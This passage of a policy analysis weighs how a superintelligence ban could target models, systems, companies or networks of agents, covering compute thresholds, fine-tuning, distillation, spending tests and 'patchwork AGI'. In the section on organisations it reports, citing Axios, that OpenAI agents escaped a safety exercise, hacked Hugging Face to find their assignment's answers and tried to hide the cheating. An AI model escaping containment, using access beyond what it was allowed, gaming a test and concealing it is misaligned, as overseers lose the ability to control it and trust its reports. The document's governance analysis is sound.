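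The treaty also leaves unclear whether its research ban applies to prompting and scaffolds, which are not on its list of frontier methods. The examples of restricted software research in Article VIII are all about training, but the notes include inference algorithms in what a ban would need to cover. Scher and colleagues know that a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at something important, and they want the technical body to watch for this. If the body found such a method, it could lower the limits on future training, but that would not affect the old model.

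### When two models are the same model

A law that bans a particular model needs a rule for which altered versions still count as that model. A hash can't identify them, since anyone can change one weight and get a new hash. The natural alternative is to go by descent, so that any model made from a banned model is banned too.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, worked this way. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the bill's category of "covered model derivative", which included exact copies of a large model and copies fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A copy fine-tuned with more than that, at a cost of more than $10 million, counted as a new covered model. The category also included any copy "combined with other software", so M with a browser and a scaffold would legally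 have been a version of M. A law that regulates models can therefore also cover the systems people build from them.

Covering a model because of its descent works only if its parent was covered. Under SB 1047, a developer could apparently have taken a model below the threshold and fine-tuned it heavily without the extra training being counted. Pistillo and Villalobos propose, for American rules, counting fine-tuning towards a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base this figure on published data on how models improve with scale, which suggest that about 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement they could distinguish from chance. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. This matters because one popular website alone hosts more than 80,000 modified versions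 of Llama, Meta's family of open models.

However, the percentage measures how much compute goes into changing a model, and a small amount can sometimes improve the model greatly. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved a model's results on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the compute used in pre-training. MIRI's limit is instead fixed at 10²³ operations. That is 1% of the training compute for a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, and it is stricter than the 15% rule for any model that took more than about 7 × 10²³.

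Compression raises a different difficulty. Engineers often store each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits on cheaper chips. This can change nearly every number in the file while the model behaves much as before. SB 1047 would have covered compressed copies, because its definition of derivatives included copies with changes other than fine-tuning. MIRI's treaty would not count simple rounding as a training run, since nothing is learned. It wouldn't need to, because it lets people keep using old models.

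Merging is harder to classify. It averages the weights of two models with the same architecture, which can produce a model with some of the strengths of both. The averaging takes very little compute and involves no search or learning, so it probably falls outside MIRI's definition of a training run, even though it produces new weights. A court using California's wording could call the merged model a derivative of both parents. MIRI's draft has no rule for adding the parents' training compute together.

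Distillation is the hardest case for a law based on descent. A developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can have a different size and architecture and need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so it isn't a copy in the ordinary sense. An expert can usually tell that one model was fine-tuned from another by comparing their weights, but the same comparison may not reveal distillation. The UK bill would have courts destroy every derivative of forbidden weights, so a judge might have to decide whether a student counts as a derivative.

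Pistillo and Villalobos avoid the question of descent by asking how much compute the developer would have needed to train an equally good model from scratch, which they call "adjusted compute". In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones while using 60% less compute, and they suggest that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold saving. With a tenfold saving, a distilled model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just inside MIRI's limit, would match an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10²⁴. Inspectors could prevent that by leaving distillation off the approved list, but they wouldn't see a distilled model trained with less than 10²² FLOP. Adjusted compute is also hypothetical, so a company and its regulator could argue about it for years.

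Partly trained models need a rule as well. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and inspectors discover it at 9 × 10²³, when the latest checkpoint is still below the limit. Under MIRI's Article IV, the government must halt the run, which can restart only with permission, but nobody has to delete the checkpoint. An employee who took a copy could continue the training somewhere else. The UK bill deals with this better because it requires a court to have partly trained models destroyed after a conviction.

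### Models that already exist

MIRI's treaty mostly forbids making model weights rather than having them. Anyone could keep, copy and run a model that predates the treaty. Scher and colleagues explain that developers have already published the weights of many such models and nobody can stop people from using them. Governments can still try to prevent large modifications.

This works only if no existing model is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues concede that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. They say the same of a model that could automate much of AI research, because it could find more efficient algorithms that undo the limits on hardware.

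Inference is much harder to police than training. With the methods of 2025, a large training run needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables between groups of chips, which would still let them run models but not train big ones. Slow cables can't separate dangerous uses of a model from harmless ones, though. Inspectors would have to know what the model was working on, which could mean reading private conversations and company secrets. They would also miss some inference entirely, because sixteen chips are enough to serve DeepSeek-R1, and a strong open model can therefore run on a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

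*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) takes the objection further. It argues that if developers get most of their future gains by using more compute to run models for customers, the weights will matter less and training thresholds will stop working as a basis for regulation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can often substitute for about 100 times more training compute, within limits. The objection has less force if the extra inference goes into training new models inside the laboratory, where a ban on training could still apply.

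MIRI replies that the halt must come early, before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run. This is consistent, but it makes the case for banning trained models depend on the date. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AI did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. Since then, OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and the sponsors of the American bill have said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. If the sponsors are right, MIRI's condition for controlling inference has already been met.

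A ban could still target weights in that situation, but it would have to cover possession and use as well as training. It would work best for closed models, because the few companies that hold the files could delete them or lock them away under inspection. For a dangerous model with open weights, governments would have to look for the chips running it, including clusters much smaller than those MIRI's treaty monitors.

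## The case for regulating whole systems

Model M can send an email, spend money or break into a network only after somebody loads its weights onto chips and connects it to tools and accounts. How well it does these things depends on how long it may run, what its scaffold lets it remember and what its passwords give it access to. A ban on dangerous systems could therefore cover a new scaffold or a huge increase in inference compute, which MIRI's limits on training don't cover. It could also exempt M when it only translates menus, and hold whoever gave a dangerous system its passwords responsible.

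Safety engineers traditionally assess a system together with the conditions it will operate in. For a self-driving car, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, these include road layouts and speed limits. Researchers who work on the safety of the most advanced AI, however, usually study the model apart from any particular use, asking, for example, whether it could evade human control.

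The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised that habit in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. One of their examples is a phishing email, which may look like an ordinary reminder about a deadline but tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The harm is in the page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model is general biology. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

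The essay is mostly about misuse, and it makes exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could claim a similar exception, since they think nobody should have an AI able to overthrow a government, whatever its purpose. The phishing example also counts against a law on systems, because an inspector who examined the model, its scaffold and its email account would still not know whether the link was harmful. A reply to the essay, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), makes an argument that seems right for a ban too: some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its surroundings, and blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

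In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) extends the argument from safety to capability, arguing that what an agent can do depends on its scaffold as much as on its model. Ansari suggests that an ability might take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length and makes many attempts. MIRI's treaty would allow a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but experiments on scaffolds point in the same direction.

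### Whether a team of specialists must beat a single model

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue mathematically that systems of specialised agents learn far more efficiently than any single model, and call such systems a foreseeable path to AGI. If they are right, a developer might reach AGI with several medium-sized models, each below the legal limit on training.

They begin with a problem they call the Average Trap. A single model has to handle every kind of task with one set of weights, but each kind has its own best weights, so training produces a compromise. For example, a model might have a single weight, w, and two equally common tasks on which its errors are w² and (w − 2)². The best compromise is w = 1, which gives an error of 1 on each task. Two specialist models, with weights of 0 and 2, would make no errors.

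A real network, though, has billions of weights and can use different ones for different tasks, and the input usually shows which task it is. The proof excludes this by assuming that each task has one best setting of the weights in its neighbourhood and that these settings differ. Yet the next stage of the argument assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data, and fitting all the data means having one setting that suits every task in it. Liao and colleagues say the trap remains in real networks as long as the tasks push the weights in conflicting directions. But training can still reach a setting that suits every task, even if the tasks conflict along the way.

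The second stage compares how much data a single model and a group of specialists need. Describing any input takes D measurements, but describing an input from one kind of task takes a much smaller number, d. Similarly, locating a point in a room takes three numbers, but only two if the point is on a particular sheet of paper. Liao and colleagues estimate that, with N training examples, the single model has an error of about N^(−1/D) and K specialists have a combined error of about K × N^(−1/d). If D is 20, d is 5 and K is 10, the single model needs 10²⁰ examples to reach an error of 0.1, while the specialists need 10¹⁰, ten billion times fewer.

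This comparison is unfair to the single model. Liao and colleagues assume that the data for each task lie on something like the sheet of paper, but they give the single model the error rate for data that fill the whole room. A simple program without specialists can do better by averaging the answers to the stored examples most similar to each new question. On the sheet, the distance to the nearest examples shrinks as it stores more of them, at a rate that depends on d, however large the room is. A single model can therefore have the faster rate too, and the ten-billion-fold gap disappears.

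The calculation also treats the tasks as having almost nothing in common, but real tasks share grammar, arithmetic and facts about the world. Liao and colleagues correct for this with a measure of overlap, γ, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. With the numbers above, and ignoring constants, the specialists need 10⁵ × 10^(−15(1 − γ)) times as much data as the single model. They lose their advantage when γ reaches two-thirds. At 0.8 they need 100 times as much data, and they would need less than the single model only if the required error were below about 0.02.

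The paper's other results have problems too. Liao and colleagues say there is an ideal number of agents, because more agents can specialise further but make it harder to send each task to the right one. But in their formula, unless adding agents also lowers d, both parts of the error grow with K, so the ideal number would be one. Their main theorem extends the argument to agents that pass work to one another. They claim that the team's error falls "exponentially faster" as data increase, but they give no proof, and in their own formulas both errors are powers of N, so the gap does not grow exponentially with the data.

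Even a sound proof would not show that a ban should name systems. Some single models, called mixtures of experts, contain a switch that sends each input to specialised parts of the network. Liao and colleagues accept that these work like their simplest team, so one file of weights can hold all the specialists. The agents in their proof also have separate weights, so the result does not apply to 10,000 copies of M, which would all share the same compromise. Agents' achievements so far, such as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, are much better evidence that ability depends on the system.

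### Systems that nobody has assembled yet

Regulators would have far more to inspect under a law on systems than under a law on models, because people can build any number of systems from one model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes another developer's model or builds a scaffold around it. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI models grew from just over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Many other people work with open weights. A scaffold can be harder to find than a fine-tuned model, since its author can write it in private and never share it.

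Most of this building happens after release, when no single party knows everything about the result. M's developer cannot predict every tool that customers will attach. Customers may not know how the developer trained M, and they may be unable to examine it properly if they can reach it only over the internet. Williams and colleagues note that a downstream developer can weaken a model's safety features without realising it.

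The builder may also be impossible to identify. Ansari distinguishes the developer of a model, the company that runs it, the user, and whoever fine-tunes it or writes the scaffold. These could be four unconnected parties in different countries. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI in use and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. But that technology is reliable only if the company running the model cooperates and the users have limited skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable government running its own models, and fine-tuning can remove any controls inside the model. Ansari's ratings are also based on commercial services, so they are weak evidence about people who run open weights at home.

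Timing is the worst difficulty for a ban. If the crime is assembling a dangerous system, a company may lawfully train, store and sell M until somebody connects the last part. Governments accept a similar delay with kitchen knives, acting only when someone misuses one, because a single knife can do only limited damage. A superintelligence might do irreversible damage within days of being assembled, about as long as OpenAI's agents spent on the Navier–Stokes problem.

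Supporters of system-based rules can reply that testers need not wait for customers to build the dangerous version. Testers can put M in the best scaffold reasonably available, give it tools and plenty of inference compute, and see what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended something similar for misuse. They said testers should assume that people can misuse a model, and should build better attack tools to find out what criminals will soon be able to do. They also argued in AI Snake Oil that outsiders should lead this work, because a company that builds a powerful hacking tool from its own model may have to admit that it is selling something dangerous. A ban would make that conflict of interest worse, since a thorough test could make the company's product illegal.

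A law can then treat M as the system it could easily become. This largely solves the problem of timing, but it gives up part of the original argument, because inspectors are examining models again and M no longer counts as harmless just because it is on a disk. Williams and colleagues propose a similar compromise for ordinary regulation. They would require the original developers to reduce the risks from later modification, and add rules for downstream developers only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. One drawback is that the original developers might restrict customers' changes too much.

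### What "easily modified" would have to mean

The early summary of the American bill by Sanders and Casar does not define when a system "can easily be modified". A workable definition would have to limit the money, time, skill and compute allowed for the modification. For example, a model might count as anything that five professional engineers could turn it into within 30 days, for up to $1 million, using published methods. Those numbers are only an illustration, but changing any of them would change which models are legal.

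The limit on money should probably be a fixed sum, because how easily somebody can pay for a change does not depend on what the developer spent. A percentage of the original training cost, much like the percentage Pistillo and Villalobos use for compute, would tie the limit to that spending. One percent of a $300 million training run is $3 million, which few hobbyists have, while 1% of a $1 million run is only $10,000.

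The budget should cover running the modified system as well as building it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that a measure that leaves out inference may underestimate what a model can do. Counting the cost of running the system also helps with the problem of copies. Launching 10,000 copies of M could count as a modification, but a single copy on a laptop would be illegal only if a dangerous group of copies could be run within the budget. A $1 million limit would exclude a collective like the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, while a $10 million limit might include it.

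A law that covers what a model could do after modification could assume a fixed level of skill, so that the same file is treated the same way whoever has it. The standard in ControlAI's draft UK bill varies by person, because it judges recklessness by what a reasonable person with "the same knowledge, expertise, and resources" would have done. Applied to modification, it could make a file illegal for OpenAI and legal for a student, who could then pass it to someone more skilled. Patent law has a fixed standard, based on whether an invention would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Ordinary skill may be too low a standard for open weights, because those who download them include experts and foreign governments.

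The definition also needs a rule about adding other models. Otherwise, connecting a calculator to a superintelligence would count as modifying the calculator into one. The test should therefore compare what the engineers can build with M to what they could build without it. This resembles the "marginal risk" that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to measure, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. The comparison would have to exclude illegal models, because if one leaked, every equally dangerous model could become lawful.

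Even a well-funded test can miss a way to make M dangerous. One team might fail to find one in 30 days, but thousands of groups could try after M's release, and only one of them has to succeed. Testers would therefore need a larger budget than the legal definition specifies.

Deciding whether later inventions should count is harder. If only the methods known at release count, a developer can be fairly sure whether M is legal, but M stays legal even after somebody publishes a scaffold that makes it dangerous. If later methods count, people who obtained M lawfully could become criminals as soon as somebody publishes a new one. The UK draft judges improvements in dangerous skills on evidence "reasonably available at the relevant time". Lawmakers could judge the original release by that standard, require regular retesting, and make continued use a crime only after officials have published a warning.

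That would work for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw, but open weights would have to pass a stricter test before publication. If the cost of a given modification fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite for training, a modification that cost $81 million when M came out would cost $1 million four years later. To be confident that M would stay outside the definition for those four years, testers would have to check what someone could do to it with $81 million, and few testing organisations could afford that.

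## The case for regulating the organisations that build AI

A law on models or systems needs a rule for when a modified one counts as new. A law on organisations can avoid much of that difficulty because it applies to the whole company, however often its products change. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach, comparing AI companies to banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, since a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as organisations because one failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. AI products also change quickly, and their safety depends on how a company trains, tests, guards and runs them. The paper discusses supervising the few companies that build the most advanced AI, not a ban.

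### Why training compute is a poor trigger

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released the reasoning model o1, which was much smaller and took far less compute to train than many people had expected. It outperformed other leading models, especially in mathematics and programming, and did better the longer it ran. OpenAI also released o1-mini, which was far smaller than o1 but still beat many leading models in those two subjects. Experts disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

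Counting the operations is also difficult. If one model writes practice examples for another, a statute has to specify whether that compute counts. If a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, someone has to decide whether to count the repeated part twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company that uses a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient architecture, then uses that architecture to train a new model below the threshold. A law could cover the new model because a model above the threshold designed it, but people or smaller models may have done much of the design, and the new model may design others. Models that learn during use raise a similar problem. Two states could answer these questions differently, and companies would have an incentive to count in the way that gives the lowest total.

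Some questions about what to count have reasonable answers. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded versions and any teacher model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would let developers estimate what they can't measure, but would require an itemised report that officials could audit. They accept that grey areas will remain, such as basic research that later contributes to a model. An architecture designed by another AI seems to be another grey area.

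A law could instead apply only once a model shows a dangerous ability, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about how to measure such abilities, which may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for them.

### The $1 billion trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a spending threshold. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is any individual or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research and development counts if its express or foreseeable aim is a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as people. The law would still have to describe a type of model, but only to determine which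 spending counts. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could count only spending on compute.

A company would find it hard to escape this test by changing its methods. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) reports that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that the rules did not cover. A developer could similarly respond to a limit on training compute by relying more on inference, but its research budget would probably stay above $1 billion.

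*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts at the governor's request, advises against thresholds based on general features of a company. A threshold based on number of employees could miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which may be relatively small, but cover a huge firm in another industry that is only trying out AI. A threshold based on AI spending would mostly avoid those mistakes. But the report's main example is DeepSeek, a small company that built a very influential model, and a high spending threshold could miss the next such company.

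Once a company is above the threshold, the law can regulate conduct that no test of a model would reveal. The company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the staff and other software it works with. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. It might also own two models that are dangerous only together, such as a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has some.

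The July incident that Sanders cited when announcing the American bill fits this argument. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating. Rules on selling AI products would not have covered an exercise like this, but rules on how a company contains its experiments could have.

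Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies might report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything they are training, storing or running, and report important decisions in between. Nobody would then need to decide whether a slightly altered model was a new one.

### Thresholds that combine compute and spending

Several later American proposals combine a compute threshold with a financial one, as California's SB 53 already does with revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, combined with either $500 million in annual AI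 revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold. It covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

These differences matter for companies that are unusual in some way. The table applies each test to four invented ones.

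| Company | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Anthropic | Michigan bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $2 billion on research, including $600 million on training; largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Covers | Misses | Covers | Covers |
| Spends $150 million, mostly on one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP; no revenue | Misses | Covers | Misses | Covers |
| Spends $60 million, mostly on one run of 10²⁶ FLOP using cheaper chips; no revenue | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
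| Trains nothing, but spends $2 billion running another company's agents in its own business | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

At about $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million, so the blueprint's two conditions roughly coincide. If the price halved, a company could train one such model for $50 million and stay outside the law. Under the blueprint, the regulator would regularly review the compute threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. That would help keep the law up to date, but it would bring back the problem of measuring dangerous abilities.

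Casper and colleagues would apply a law to any project that passed either a cost threshold or a compute threshold, because developers can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can use less compute by paying people to write training examples instead of generating them more cheaply with a model. Requiring both, as the blueprint and Anthropic do, spares small companies costly paperwork but lets a developer escape the law by staying below just one threshold. For a ban on something that might kill everyone, missing a developer is far worse than inspecting one unnecessarily, so Casper and colleagues' approach seems better.

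Revenue is a particularly poor trigger for a ban, because a laboratory that builds a superintelligence in secret may have no revenue. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, by the investment firm a16z, argues that revenue separates small companies from large ones better than training costs do. That may be true, although a16z invests in start-ups and would benefit from such thresholds.

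### From supervising companies to banning superintelligence

Under a transparency law with a $1 billion spending threshold, a company that spends $900 million has fewer reports to file. But if a ban had the same threshold, that company could lawfully build a superintelligence.

Lawmakers could forbid anyone to spend more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. Auditors could check this, and nobody would have to define superintelligence. But the limit would in effect ban large AI companies rather than superintelligence. It would stop work that nobody considers dangerous, including some safety research, and would allow any breakthrough that cost less than the limit.

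The alternative is to forbid everyone to build superintelligence and use the spending threshold only to decide which companies get inspectors. The ban in the early summary by Sanders and Casar applies to any "person or entity" that develops or deploys superintelligence, whatever their budget. But officials would still have to choose between models, systems and groups of agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan could avoid those distinctions because their law would require companies to describe whatever they had, whereas a court that orders a company to destroy something has to identify it.

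Supervision would still help a ban by providing evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates the group's blueprint with an invented company, Unicorn AI, where ten to twelve federal examiners work permanently. They would notice if a safety test that used to take six weeks took two. Every quarter, Unicorn reports how much of its computing power goes to research without human direction and what share of the results people check. When it hands much of its testing to a new group of agents, it has four business days to report the change. Records like these could help prove the UK bill's offence of pursuing automated AI research, which depends partly on how much people contribute.

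But the blueprint stops well short of a ban. Unicorn needs no licence to train a model. It gives 45 days' notice before using a finished model internally, and federal testers normally have 30 days to examine it. If that model were a superintelligence, the system a ban is meant to prevent would already exist. Senior officials can halt development in an emergency, but the order lapses after 72 hours unless they ask a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, whereas supporters of a ban want to stop the work before harm is imminent.

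A ban could also make it riskier for companies to report honestly. Under the blueprint, the government can never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. If possessing a superintelligence were a crime, a company that reported a surprising result could be confessing to that crime. Lawmakers could protect a company that stopped work and reported promptly, while still requiring it to give up the model.

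The summary by Sanders and Casar proposes punishing organisations with the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forcing a company to close. Closing a company doesn't delete its models' weights, which could be among the most valuable assets left for its creditors. The summary addresses this separately by proposing that a new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The researchers would also leave with what they know, so a ban would have to apply to them as individuals too.

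### Splitting a company or moving it abroad

A developer planning to spend $1.5 billion could create three companies and give each $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. They add that so few companies can build the most advanced AI that an attempt to split one up would be obvious. A draft statute by Ball treats two companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. Control can mean holding 25% of the votes, appointing most of the board, or having a controlling influence in some other way. The draft also counts contracted services as research spending, which makes it harder to hide costs by outsourcing the work.

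Companies with separate owners are harder to regulate. Casper and colleagues would count formal partners as a single developer, and would usually exempt models that a developer downloads free from someone else. Under that exemption, one company could publish a partly trained model and another could finish it, and without an agreement between them, neither would be responsible for the whole. If a company finished a model it had published itself, Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything it had published in roughly the previous six months.

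An affiliate rule can include foreign subsidiaries, provided officials can see their accounts, but it does not help if the whole organisation moves abroad. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* offers no answer to this. *Radical Optionality* warns that strict rules could push AI development into countries with less oversight, and a ban would give companies a much stronger reason to move than a reporting duty. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems' outputs people use there. Yew and colleagues point out that a company could avoid the Act by keeping its products out of the EU. In 2025 they found little documented evidence of companies avoiding the Act, but someone who wanted a superintelligence for private use would not need European customers.

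Controlling access to chips gives governments more influence over a company that moves abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making the latest AI chips available only to developers who accept oversight. This could work if the company moved to a small country with no chip industry, but would have less effect if it moved to a country that makes its own chips.

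### Newcomers, governments and stolen weights

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $111 million in two years and $12 million in four, even if chips got no cheaper. At the 60-fold rate that MIRI's analysis suggests, the same training would cost about $17 million after one year. Newcomers could then build today's most advanced AI while staying far below the $1 billion threshold.

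Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread this widely. They reply that the largest companies would still pose special risks and need special supervision, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They mention strict limits on possessing and using powerful models, though they worry about personal liberty and doubt that such limits would work without close international cooperation. They have more confidence in protecting essential services against attack. Their point about the largest companies is a good defence of a transparency law, which can be useful even if it covers only the leading companies. It is a much weaker defence of a ban, because a superintelligence from a small company could be as dangerous as one from a large company.

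Supporters of a ban can also reply that newcomers that build models cheaply often depend on the leading companies. DeepSeek-V3 learned from a stronger model. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If the largest companies had stopped before reaching superintelligence, newcomers would have none to copy and would have to make the last advances themselves. That would probably slow them down, though cheaper training would still help them.

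Government projects fall outside a law written for private companies. A military laboratory may have a secret budget, and American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute doesn't include the government. Even if "entity" included a federal agency, the government would be unlikely to prosecute its own programme. A treaty covers government projects better because it binds governments directly and can give foreign inspectors access, as MIRI's draft does.

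Open weights weaken a law on companies because it may cover only the publisher. Officials could inspect that company before it published M, but afterwards thousands of people could modify M for far less than $1 billion. Even ordinary reporting rules then become unclear. *More on SB 53* raises the question of who must report under the Californian law when someone unconnected with the original developer has substantially modified a model.

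Supervision is most useful before weights are stolen, when inspectors can check the developer's security and staff vetting, which are features of the organisation rather than the model. But the spending test would not cover a thief who copies M or a criminal group that buys the file for $20 million, because neither has spent anything on research. To cover them, a ban would need a separate offence of possessing the weights.

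The law can also fail to cover customers who pay to use M. One of them could connect thousands of copies of M into a collective more dangerous than anything its developer had tested, without training a model or holding its weights.

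## The case for regulating networks of agents with many owners

A prosecutor has someone to charge if one customer connects thousands of copies of M into a dangerous collective, but if each copy belongs to a different customer, all of them may be obeying the law. None has trained a model above a compute limit, assembled a dangerous system or spent $1 billion on research. Rules written for models, systems or companies could therefore fail to cover these customers, even if their agents can together do what a ban forbids. The case for regulating networks depends on that gap and on whether superhuman ability could arise this way.

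### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the first AGI may be a group of agents, none of which has general ability alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Most safety research assumes a single powerful AI from a single developer, who could test it before release. A patchwork might have no developer to test it and no release date.

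By dividing labour, a group of agents can get round the limits of each member, such as how much text a model can take in at once or which tools it can use. An agent that does a task badly can pass it to one with more skill or better tools, and several agents can split a task that none could do alone. Nobody has to plan this, because it is often the cheapest way to get work done. The most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and specialised agents handle what those models can't.

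Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that none of four agents could have produced alone. Agent A takes the request and sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse trends in those figures. Agent A then writes the summary.

The example shows less than it seems to, because the agents differ mainly in their tools. One present-day agent with a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code could do all four jobs. A patchwork would matter more to a ban if its members had skills or information that nobody could easily combine in one system, perhaps because rival companies held them.

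Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can exchange information much faster than people can, and that one coordinating agent could deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. A group's ability might therefore keep growing past human level to superhuman as it gained members, provided there was enough computing power to run them. Its ability could also jump with a better program for dividing up the work. The group might hire people for physical tasks while the agents set the goals.

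*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described this idea before today's agents existed. It pictured a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which AI reaches a superhuman level as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task such as translation or aerospace design. One of those tasks is developing new services, so the collection can come to do almost anything, although no single service can. AI would speed up AI research, but the improvements would be spread across many tools, not made inside one machine that rewrites itself.

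Drexler thought this future offered ways to avoid some of the dangers of a single general agent. A translation service can use extensive knowledge of the world without making plans to change it, and engineers can test a stable product thoroughly before release. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a future of many specialised parts but find it less reassuring, because testing each part would not reveal what the parts can do together.

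Since 2019, companies have built many specialised services on a few general-purpose models, which weakens the argument for a separate law on networks. If thousands of agents run on M or one of its rivals, a law on models can affect most of them by regulating a handful of developers. That would not work if the models had open weights, or if each model was too small for the law to cover.

How much such a network could do also depends on how easily agents can be connected. Common technical standards already let an agent find and use a tool or another agent without custom-built software. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is making it much cheaper to find partners, negotiate with them and enforce agreements. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become agent-only where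 agents are faster or cheaper than people.

There was little sign of such networks by the middle of 2026. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government. They had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect different agents, even across its own departments. They describe a small exception in AI Village, a long-running experiment. Its organisers asked the agents to deal with agents outside the experiment, and the agents set up a public contact page and listed themselves in online directories.

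### Noticing a patchwork

A patchwork AGI might arrive without anyone recognising it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve a broad range of tasks no member can solve alone. An observer could also track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. Another sign would be an "intelligence core", their term for a lasting cluster of agents with unusually heavy traffic between them.

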